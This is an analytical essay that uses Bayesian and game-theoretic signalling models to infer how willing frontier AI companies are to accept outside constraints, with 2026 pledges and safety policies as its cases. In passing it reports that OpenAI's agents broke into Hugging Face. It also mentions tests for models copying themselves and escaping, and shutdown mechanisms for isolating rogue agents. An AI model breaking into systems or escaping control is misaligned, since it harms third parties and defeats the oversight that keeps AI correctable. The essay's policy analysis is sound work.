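# Inferring AI developers' willingness to accept external constraints from their responses to repeated safety proposals

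## What willingness means and how a response can reveal it

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Since 2023, legislators, campaign groups and some of the companies' own executives have proposed limits on that work, including pauses in training, outside inspectors, codes of practice and laws. It is hard to know how much outside control a company would accept because it often has reasons not to say, but its replies to proposals are usually public. Inferring its willingness from those replies is a problem in probability and game theory, the branch of mathematics that models how parties act when each one's best choice depends on what the others do.

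In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading AI company give a resident team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, answered that his company would do the same, according to *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026). Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). What does Altman's answer reveal about how much control OpenAI would accept? Trust will not settle the matter, since few people trust the industry's word, as *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) pointed out three days later.

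### Terms

Here, a developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. The proposer is whoever makes a safety proposal and learns from the answer. This can be a legislature, a regulator, a campaign group or, as in September, a rival company.

An external constraint is a limit on a developer that someone else can check or enforce and that the developer cannot drop alone. One example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in September 2026, does not qualify because it is voluntary and a signatory can drop it alone. A company can also drop its internal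 safety policy alone, however strict the policy is. OpenAI revised its own safety framework in 2025 to allow for relaxing its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, a change that Rodriguez describes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. That clause is defensible, but a company that adopts such a policy still makes the final decision itself, so it is a mistake to count the adoption as acceptance of outside control.

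Altman's yes falls somewhere in between. Evaluators with desks and laptops inside a company can check a good deal, but Anthropic took on the commitment unilaterally and could end it the same way. This is presumably why Amodei also called on governments to require it of the other companies. Until a government does, a developer that admits evaluators has shown that it will let outsiders watch, but not that it will let them stop anything.

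Tolerance is the strictest constraint a developer would rather accept than refuse under stated conditions. A company can tolerate a much stricter limit when it also binds rivals than when the company acts alone. Under Amodei's three-step plan, for example, Anthropic committed by itself only to the evaluators. Limits on the pace of progress were to come through coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. The definition also assumes that constraints can be ranked from mild to severe, which is only roughly true. One developer might welcome annual audits and oppose a sixty-day waiting period, while another has the opposite preference. This simplification does little harm when the question is about a single proposal, and a developer is then "willing" if that proposal lies within its tolerance.

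Game theorists call a player's hidden characteristics its "type". The characteristic of most interest here is tolerance. The simplest model has two types of developer, willing and unwilling.

### How much a yes is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

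odds after the response = odds before the response × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a willing developer would give this response, divided by the probability that an unwilling one would.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a developer is willing with probability 0.3, and that willing developers accept the proposal with probability 0.9 and unwilling ones with probability 0.8. Out of 100 such developers, 27 of the 30 willing ones and 56 of the 70 unwilling ones would accept. If the developer publicly accepts, the probability that it is willing rises only to 27/83, or about 0.33. The observer learns very little because unwilling developers accept almost as often as willing ones (the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125).

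If unwilling developers instead accept with probability only 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 9. Of the 100 developers, 27 willing and 7 unwilling ones accept, so the probability that an accepting developer is willing is 27/34, or about 0.79. Willing developers behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how unwilling developers behave. Observers tend to overlook the unwilling developers' behavior because it is natural to ask only whether a yes is consistent with good intentions.

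Even an unwilling developer might have said yes in September 2026. An opinion piece in The Tribune, *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, suggested that Amodei's proposals could be an effort to pre-empt government regulation as pressure rose in Congress and among voters. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, described the legislation Amodei outlined in November as regulatory capture, meaning rules whose fixed costs big labs can absorb and small firms cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. On either account, a company that did not want outside control would still have reason to agree. A post on social media is also close to what game theorists call cheap talk, a statement that the sender loses nothing by making and that binds no one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines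 costly signals, by contrast, as statements or actions whose sender suffers a penalty for failing to follow through on them.

This puts Altman's post nearer to the first worked case than to the second, but it doesn't show that he was insincere. The numbers in both cases are invented, and nobody has measured how often unwilling developers accept proposals, so two careful observers can draw different conclusions from the same acceptance.

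In the first case, where nearly everyone accepts, a refusal changes the probability of willingness more than an acceptance does. Willing developers refuse with probability 0.1 and unwilling ones with probability 0.2, so a refusal halves the odds of willingness and lowers its probability from 0.3 to about 0.18. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, makes the general point that a signal's content depends as much on the messages the sender did not send as on the one it did.

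### Why a developer refuses

"Unwilling" covers several quite different situations, though, and a proposer needs to know which one it faces.

A developer may care little about the risk. Its executives may agree with the proposer about the danger and still prefer the revenue. Companies don't give this as their reason, so an observer has to infer it from other evidence.

A developer may also care about the risk but estimate it differently. Amodei wrote in September that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he wanted to slow down. If his account of himself is right, his concern stayed the same, but his estimate of what the extra time would achieve changed. The blogger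 Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that disagreements about AI policy, when they are sincere, usually come from different expectations about the rate of progress and the abilities of future systems.

Fear of losing to competitors is the reason companies most readily admit to. Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but rivalry and the prospect of record stock market listings stand in the way. In an open letter that Zvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. A developer in this position would refuse to pause alone but might agree to pause if everyone else did.

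The last reason is an objection to the proposal's design. In September 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations for more safety measures, and Anthropic and OpenAI sent him ideas for halting dangerous systems. The Russian technology site iXBT compared them in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Anthropic would let the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a model once an independent check had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises, which might mean stopping a training run, isolating an AI agent or cutting off its network access. It would divide the duties among developers, computing providers and the firms that deploy models, according to what each controls.

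Both Anthropic and OpenAI accept that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous system. Under Anthropic's plan, a judge orders the stop, while under OpenAI's, the company's own staff operate the switch, even if the law obliges them to. If California had proposed only the court procedure to OpenAI and OpenAI had refused, the refusal could have meant that OpenAI was very willing to accept external constraints but preferred a different mechanism. It could also have meant that OpenAI was much less willing to accept them and objected to the design because it gave a judge control.

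An observer cannot tell from a refusal alone which of these four reasons a developer has. If developers with each reason would turn down a given proposal with probability 0.95, the likelihood ratio between any two reasons is 1, and by Bayes' rule the refusal leaves the observer as uncertain about the motive as before. This is a practical problem for a proposer, because the best next step depends on the reason. New evidence might persuade a developer with a different estimate, a redraft might satisfy one that dislikes the design, and an agreement that covers rivals might bring in one that fears them. Probably only compulsion would work on an indifferent developer.

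Asking developers for their reasons is of limited help, because an indifferent developer can claim any of the three more respectable reasons. Rosenstock considers two agents who assert the same ethical commitments, one honestly and one to be well received, and concludes that outsiders cannot tell them apart because nobody can detect intentions.

Even a candid company may give several reasons at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. The first is about competition and the third is an estimate of the risk, but it is unclear how much each contributes to his position. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an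 indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, a request Zvi credits to the writer Scott Alexander.

Asking whether a developer would accept a universal pause is useful because it removes competition as a reason to refuse. Suppose an observer gives each of the four possible reasons for an earlier refusal a probability of 0.25. Suppose also that a developer that refused only out of competitive fear would reject a universal pause with probability 0.2, while a developer with any of the other reasons would reject it with probability 0.95. A second refusal then lowers the probability of competitive fear from 0.25 to about 0.07, and an acceptance raises it to about 0.84. These figures assume an honest reply, but answering a hypothetical question doesn't commit the developer to anything.

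### Who is answering

The reasoning so far treats a developer as a single person. Rosenstock points out that this is a problem because a statement of principles can honestly report what its writers intend and still be useless as a signal of what the company will do.

Outsiders can see divisions within AI companies. Ya Libnan reported that in November 2026, while Amodei was rejecting a pause, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that safety researchers he knows feel their companies are trapped in a race. Policy staff, who negotiate the wording of bills, may have different priorities. Investors have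 their own interests and considerable power to press them. OpenAI's board also has limited power, as it learned in November 2023 when it dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days.

Google's willingness is harder to infer. Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, but he did so after stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. He still chairs the laboratory and is chief scientist of the parent company. An observer who cannot tell whether his endorsement commits Google to anything can infer something about his own views from it, but little about the company's.

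An inference about willingness has to concern what the organisation will do after executives, investors, policy staff and researchers have all influenced the decision. This willingness can change suddenly when one person leaves, even if nobody has changed their mind. An observer should therefore give more weight to a signed contract or a board resolution than to an executive's remarks, even if the executive is sincere.

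### Whether consent should matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the companies' willingness is the wrong thing to study in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a globally coordinated halt to the race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, and they think a workable plan cannot depend on Altman or the head of Google agreeing to it. They argue that Altman could not bring about a halt anyway, because OpenAI and Microsoft would oppose him and might replace him, and if OpenAI did shut down, another company or nation would carry on. They add that most of the executives they have dealt with do not seem honest enough to make deals with. They think governments should take advice from people who know about chips, data centres and the monitoring of foreign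 powers, and give AI companies no veto.

Similarly, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would outlaw superintelligent AI without requiring any developer's agreement. Common Dreams noted in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that Casar was promoting the bill on the day Amodei published his second essay.

Others look for arrangements that developers would join. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett designed a scheme in which frontier developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). The main attraction of this approach is speed. Amodei argued in September that companies should voluntarily set standards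 together because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), and eleven weeks later Congress had passed no such law.

If no pause comes, Alexander would have the more careful companies build dangerous systems first and use their lead to make them safe. Some opponents of the AI race also criticize this approach. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that it is in practice the same as racing openly for dominance, since both assume that "we" are the good side and should therefore get there first. For anyone who relies on the good companies, misjudging which ones are good would have very serious consequences.

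Yudkowsky and Soares have a strong argument against making any plan depend on an executive's agreement. It is a much weaker argument against studying executives' answers, and they do some of this inference themselves. If a policymaker must consult the head of a lab, they suggest Hassabis, with low confidence, because he is the only one they have seen consistently keep his word. The two camps are also closer than they look on the need for law, since Amodei calls for binding legislation in his second essay, arguing that nothing else will make every company comply. A legislature can pass such a law without knowing whether he means it, but it still needs to estimate how developers will behave under the law, if only to decide how many inspectors to pay for.

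## Agreement that costs nothing

OpenAI gave up nothing by publishing Altman's September post about evaluators, and the post didn't commit it to anything. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel developed the theory of such messages, known as cheap talk, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), and Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin explained it to a wider audience in *Cheap Talk* (1996). Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want roughly the same outcome, but not when every speaker, honest or not, wants the listener to believe the same thing.

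### Why everyone sends the same message

In the example of willing and unwilling developers, each developer again has a 0.3 probability of being willing. Suppose a reputation for willingness is worth 5 units to either type because it brings friendlier press coverage, easier recruitment and influence over how officials draft the rules. Neither type loses anything by declaring support for regulation.

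If only willing developers declared their willingness, observers would be right to believe them, and each developer would collect its 5 units. But an unwilling developer can collect the same 5 units by making the same declaration, so unwilling developers make it too. Then 30 of every 100 developers who make the declaration are willing, the same proportion observers expected before hearing it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. This is called pooling, and willing developers can't prevent it by being sincere, because unwilling developers say the same thing.

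Farrell and Rabin use the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability. If able applicants want a demanding job and less able ones want an easy one, both kinds will tell the employer the truth. If both kinds want the demanding job, the employer learns nothing from a claim of ability. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. General support for regulation fails this test because a company unwilling to be regulated also gains from being believed.

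### Coarse but truthful messages

Crawford and Sobel studied the case in between, where the two sides' interests partly overlap. Suppose a legislature is choosing how strict to make a law, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a developer's tolerance is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. The legislature wants the law to match that tolerance, since a stricter law would provoke a fight and a milder one would give up protection. The developer wants a law 10 points below its tolerance. It still wants some strictness, because the law also restrains careless rivals. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual law and the law that side wants.

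The legislature can't believe any exact figure a developer reports here. A developer with a tolerance of 60 wants a law of 50, so it would report 50 if the legislature took reports at face value. If the legislature expected this and added 10 to every report, the developer would report 40.

Two vaguer messages are believable, though. Suppose developers with a tolerance above 70 say they could live with a strict law, and the rest say they could live only with a mild one. The legislature responds to the first message with a law of 85, the midpoint between 70 and 100, and to the second with a law of 35. A developer with a tolerance of 80 wants a law of 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it tells the truth. One with a tolerance of 40 wants 30, which is closer to 35, so it does too. A developer at exactly 70 wants 60, which is 25 points from either law, so it doesn't mind which message it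 sends.

In this model, the dividing line is at 50 plus twice the gap between the two sides' ideals. As the gap grows, fewer developers admit they could accept a strict law, and at a gap of 25 points none do. With a gap of 2 points, the scale can support five distinct messages.

Developers in this model have a reason to understate their tolerance, whereas in the previous one they had a reason to exaggerate it. Real companies face both pressures, since sounding willing can win public goodwill and sounding fragile can help them negotiate the details of a bill. A public statement reaches both the public and legislators, and Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that this can make it more credible than a private one. This is a reason to give Senate testimony somewhat more weight than a remark to a lobbyist's contact, even though neither commits the company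 to a law.

### The calls for regulation in 2023

AI Impacts (2023) collected what the leading laboratories said about regulation in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. When a senator asked Altman in May 2023 which reforms he would introduce if he were in charge, he said he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the licence away. He said he would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape, and require independent audits. That month OpenAI also proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most advanced projects and restrict deployment.

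Other companies made requests of their own. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee in July that powerful new models should have to pass testing and auditing before release. Google told the US Commerce Department in June that it preferred working with existing regulators to creating a new AI agency.

A revocable licence is a severe external constraint. Altman's request would have been strong evidence of willingness if it had made the constraint much more likely. Suppose an unwilling developer would lose 100 units under a licensing law, and endorsing the general idea raises the chance of such a law by one percentage point. The expected loss from endorsing is 1 unit, well below the 5 units of goodwill gained, so the unwilling developer endorses the idea too. If the choice were instead whether to endorse a drafted bill shortly before a vote, and the developer's support raised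 the chance of passage by 20 points, the expected loss would be 20 units and the developer would keep quiet. OpenAI did oppose a specific California safety bill the following year.

The details of OpenAI's position also left it considerable flexibility. In written answers after the hearing, Altman supported licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models, which left open whether any existing product would need a licence. He gave identical answers to two of the senators' questions, one about the most important factors in legislation and the other about which specific regulations he supported. He also warned that an overly restrictive liability framework could lead to heavy censorship of what AI offers its users, and that a lax one could let companies profit at society's expense.

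Altman's reply about a pause was more informative. Asked whether he would stop development for six months, he said that the open letter proposing it had the wrong frame and that he saw no reason not to train a new model. He wanted audits and safety standards instead of what he called a "calendar clock pause". A company that only wanted to sound agreeable would have given a warmer answer, so this is decent evidence that OpenAI would not have accepted a six-month pause in 2023, although Altman added that he expected a pause to be necessary at times. The difference between OpenAI and Google over a new agency is informative for a similar reason. The two companies asked for different things, and each presumably preferred what it asked for, which makes the difference a coarse message of the kind Crawford and Sobel described.

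### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the six as Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

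The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks whether those controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same thing. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

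Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, as Outlook India pointed out. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices.

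The accord required little new work from some signatories. AP noted that the companies already took some of these measures or had promised to. AI Central, an opinion blog, claimed that every signatory already operated all four layers. That claim fits OpenAI fairly well. It has had a written framework for testing dangerous capabilities since 2023 and an independent safety committee on its board since 2024, and it already used outside testers. Anthropic had a safety policy with internal controls from 2023, also used outside testers, and had just promised to house evaluators permanently. Google, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. These cover much of the first layer, but it is less clear that each company had a board committee receiving reports from auditors. Nvidia had also published a risk framework, but it earns most of its money from selling chips, so controls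 on training affect its business only indirectly.

The third layer was probably the newest. This auditor has to examine whether the company's own controls over the model are effective, whereas outside testers had usually examined the model itself. Since the companies choose their own auditors and the accord sets no standard for the audit, the audit could be a serious inspection or a formality.

Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for much more that month. Amodei's three-step plan would have limited the pace of development. According to AI Central, OpenAI had dropped its opposition to California safety bills, and the signatories had spent September demanding binding federal oversight. The blog concludes that the accord was weaker than anything the six had publicly demanded. This is fair for Anthropic and OpenAI, but the blog describes no other company's position, so it doesn't establish the claim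 for Nvidia or Meta. Even calling for a binding federal law carried fairly little risk in September because, as Duball reports, Trump opposed one and Congress was at an impasse.

Companies had reason to sign such a text whether or not they were willing to accept constraints, since the willing ones thought it better than nothing and the others preferred it to a law. Public concern gave both another reason to sign. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month and cited by Outlook India, 73 per cent of people worried that the companies had done too little to stop AI from causing serious harm. Unwilling companies may even have hoped that the accord would become law. Its text leaves that possibility open, and AI Central, like Sacks, sees regulatory capture, since large laboratories already have the staff and committees that the four layers require.

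One signatory, Zuckerberg, also helped to write the pact. He began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to a source cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), and then drafted it, according to reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). His signature is therefore almost no evidence that he is willing to accept external constraints, since people rarely refuse their own proposals. His choice of terms may be slightly better evidence, because he kept the external auditor when he could have left it out.

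The administration followed up through its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose first official meeting on 15 October started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force put two officials in charge of a working group on the accord but discussed no new laws or rules. On 3 December the task force met the signatories and agreed dates with them. According to the White House's account, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

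Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the accord nonbinding but thought the meeting gave it more weight. The deadlines make part of the accord easy to check, since anyone can ask a company in January who its auditor is. They also count against AI Central's claim that every signatory already had all four layers, because a deadline for hiring such auditors would have had little purpose if all six companies had already hired them.

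### What it costs to break a vague promise

Signing a pledge may constrain a company more than the argument so far has assumed. A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries made a good case for this in a comment on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. A company that abandons a pledge looks hypocritical to the public, regulators and its own employees. It may be liable for deceptive advertising if it used the pledge to sell a product, and for misleading shareholders if it is publicly traded. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures once they exist. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) similarly argues that the FTC can punish a laboratory for breaking a public commitment.

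Signing the accord is evidence of willingness if breaking it would harm a developer enough, because an unwilling developer that expected to break its promise would not sign. But this holds only if someone can show that a developer broke its promise, which depends on the accord's wording.

The FTC treats a claim as deceptive when it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A company that announced an external auditor and never hired one would clearly risk an FTC case, but one whose controls turned out to be poor would risk much less, because the accord requires "robust" controls without defining the word. Investors would have similar difficulty challenging such a promise, since American courts often dismiss vague corporate optimism as puffery that no reasonable investor would rely on.

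Suppose that a developer gains 5 units of goodwill by signing the accord and loses 50 if it is exposed as breaking its promise. If the chance of anyone proving that its controls are not robust is 2 per cent, keeping weak controls carries an expected loss of 1 unit, which is less than the gain from signing. If the chance of anyone proving that it hired no auditor is 80 per cent, hiring none carries an expected loss of 40 units. An unwilling developer will therefore sign, hire an undemanding auditor and keep its weak controls. The threat of punishment makes it do the parts of the accord that are easiest to check, which are also cheap.

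Staff are harder to satisfy than outsiders because they can see the controls for themselves. Duball writes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Employees in that position could resign or talk to reporters over a broken pledge, and so harm the company even if no court would call the pledge broken. This is the strongest version of the objection, and it applies most to companies whose researchers care about safety and could easily find work elsewhere.

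The threat from the FTC is hard to assess. AI Central reports that the day after the signing, the agency disclosed an investigation into the disclosure and containment practices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. However, the investigation had begun weeks before the accord, so it shows that the companies already faced some legal risk, not that signing added to it. The companies' record on the similar pledges they made at the White House in 2023 is uneven.

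### Refusing a nearly free offer

The less a proposal demands of developers, the less anyone learns from an acceptance and the more they may learn from a refusal. Suppose that 98 per cent of willing developers and 90 per cent of unwilling ones would sign a text like the accord. If 300 of 1,000 developers are willing, then 294 willing and 630 unwilling developers sign, so a signature raises the probability that a developer is willing only from 0.30 to 0.32. Six willing and 70 unwilling developers refuse, so a refusal lowers that probability from 0.30 to 0.08.

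Refusal is evidence of unwillingness only if willing developers have almost no reason to refuse, and sometimes they do have one. A company that wants binding law might worry that a vague accord would reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate. If one willing developer in five refused for that reason, 60 willing and 70 unwilling developers would refuse. A refusal would then be evidence of willingness, raising its probability to 0.46, and a signature would lower it slightly, to 0.28.

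A developer may also object to the precedent because it expects something stricter to follow. The accord's line about turning its steps into law gives a cautious company grounds for this objection, even if it already has all four layers in place. Its refusal would show that it dislikes the law it expects, but would be weak evidence about whether it could accept the accord itself. One way to separate these cases is to ask the company what it would sign instead. A company that finds the text too weak should be able to name a stronger one, though doing so is a risk because somebody might draft it.

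Several executives came to the White House on 29 September but did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. A missing signature is a refusal only if somebody offered the company the text, so the first calculation may not apply to these companies, even to Microsoft and Amazon, which train large models of their own. Zuckerberg had only about a week to put the accord together, and he or the White House may not have asked everyone in the room to sign. To learn about Microsoft's tolerance for external constraints, a proposer would have to send it the accord and ask for a public reply.

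## Actions that cost an unwilling developer more

Signing the White House Accord was easy for every company that did it, so the signatures reveal little. Some of the same companies made real sacrifices in 2026. OpenAI stopped training its best models for a time, and Anthropic postponed its next one. An action that loses a company revenue can still be as uninformative as signing was. It is evidence of good faith only if an unwilling developer would have lost more by taking it, and enough more to be deterred.

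### The difference in cost

Michael Spence modeled this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the example. Employers in his model can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Education makes neither worker more productive, but each unit of it takes the productive worker half a unit of effort and the unproductive worker a full unit.

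If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, either worker would gain 1 in wages by qualifying. Qualifying costs the productive worker 0.75 and the unproductive worker 1.5, so only the productive worker does it, and the employers correctly identify who is productive.

Suppose a reputation for willingness is worth 10 to any developer, and pausing training would earn it. If the pause costs a willing developer 6 and an unwilling one 14, the willing developer gains 4 by pausing and the unwilling one loses 4. Only willing developers would then pause, so an observer who sees a pause can be certain that the developer is willing.

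If pausing costs the willing developer 6 and the unwilling one 8 instead, both benefit from pausing because the reputation is worth more than either cost. An observer who gave a developer a 0.3 probability of being willing should still give it 0.3 after seeing it pause, even though pausing costs the unwilling type more. At costs of 12 and 20, neither type pauses.

The same pause can leave an unwilling developer worse off than a willing one, even if both lose the same revenue. Suppose each loses 14. A willing developer that values the extra safety work at 8 has a net loss of only 6, while an unwilling developer places no value on that work and bears the full loss of 14. Outsiders can roughly estimate the lost revenue, but they can't see how much a company values the safety work.

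In practice, unwilling developers differ from one another. Suppose 70 of 100 developers are unwilling, and 14 of those 70 have a private reason to pause that brings their cost below 10. Those 14 pause along with the 30 willing developers, so the probability that a pausing developer is willing is 30/44, or about 0.68. The size of the reward also matters. A company about to go public might value a reputation for responsibility at 16, so a cost of 14 would no longer deter it.

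### Four ways to pay

CSET sorts costly signals into four kinds: tying hands, sinking costs, installment costs and reducible costs. The list appears in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), its study of how governments and companies can show what they intend to do with AI, and comes from research on international conflict. James Fearon described the first two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), and Kai Quek added the other two in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies all four to how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI.

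A developer limits its later choices when it makes a promise that would be damaging to break, such as a public commitment to test every model before release. The promise carries much risk only for a developer that expects to break it, and only if someone can prove the breach.

A sunk cost is one that the developer pays at the start and can't recover later. Fearon's standard example is a state mobilising its troops. CSET's examples for AI include large investments in facilities for testing models. A test facility costs willing and unwilling developers the same amount, so building one distinguishes them only if the willing developer benefits more from it.

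Installment costs are burdens that a company commits to bearing in the future. For example, a company might accept years of outside verification, or install tools that account for chip use in its data centres. Such commitments are useful to an observer who worries that the company will lose interest, because the company has to keep meeting them.

A developer also pays reducible costs at the start, but it can recover some of the money through its later actions. CSET gives the example of investing in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. Suppose this investment costs 12, and a developer recovers 6 if it later uses the resulting tools to satisfy inspectors. A willing developer plans to do that, so it pays 6 in the end. An unwilling one plans to keep inspectors out, so it would pay the full 12 for a reputation worth only 10.

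Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war afterwards, because a leader who has made it hard to back down may have to fight. Developers face a milder version of this danger, since a company that has made a promise hard to break may be stuck with it even if it proves to be a bad one. Before the 2024 US election, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warned in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that a decisive signal might require giving up more flexibility than some parties would accept.

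Quek also ran experiments to test the theory of the four mechanisms. Quek's earlier experimental paper, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), found gaps between senders and receivers of costly signals. Spence's model assumes that the audience draws the correct inference, so these gaps are a reason for caution in applying it directly. However, Quek's experiments were about conflict between states, and they can't show how a regulator would react to a company.

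### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known attempt by an AI company to bind itself. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set precautions for each. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to take the matching precautions. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, adopted in February 2026.

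Anthropic benefited considerably from the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, argued that the company and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were considering stricter rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. Their exchange appears in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique Zvi published in April 2026.

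How much an observer should have inferred from the promise in 2023 depends on the penalty for breaking it. Suppose again that the goodwill and the recruits are worth 10, and that there is an even chance the policy will one day require a pause. An unwilling developer would plan to break the promise if that day came. If the penalty is 30, the expected loss is 15, which is more than the promise is worth, so an unwilling developer doesn't make it. If the penalty is only 8, the expected loss is 4, and an unwilling developer makes the promise too.

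Anthropic's staff gave the impression that the penalty was high. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that anyone who doubted this had not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. The penalty seemed lower from the policy's text, because Anthropic had kept the right to revise it, and version 2 also had an exception in case a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards.

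These two sources lead to different conclusions. If nine in ten willing developers would publish such a policy, an observer who trusted the staff might have thought that only two in ten unwilling developers would, and so would have raised the probability of willingness from 0.3 to 0.66. An observer who relied on the text might have thought that seven in ten unwilling developers would, and so would have raised the probability only to 0.36.

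The penalty also depended on the developer's own risk assessments, a weakness that was hard to see from outside. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, wrote that the old policy put enormous pressure on the company's assessments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one of the upper thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, at great commercial cost. Karnofsky had felt this pressure, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls. A less scrupulous developer could have technically kept its promise by never finding that a model had reached a threshold.

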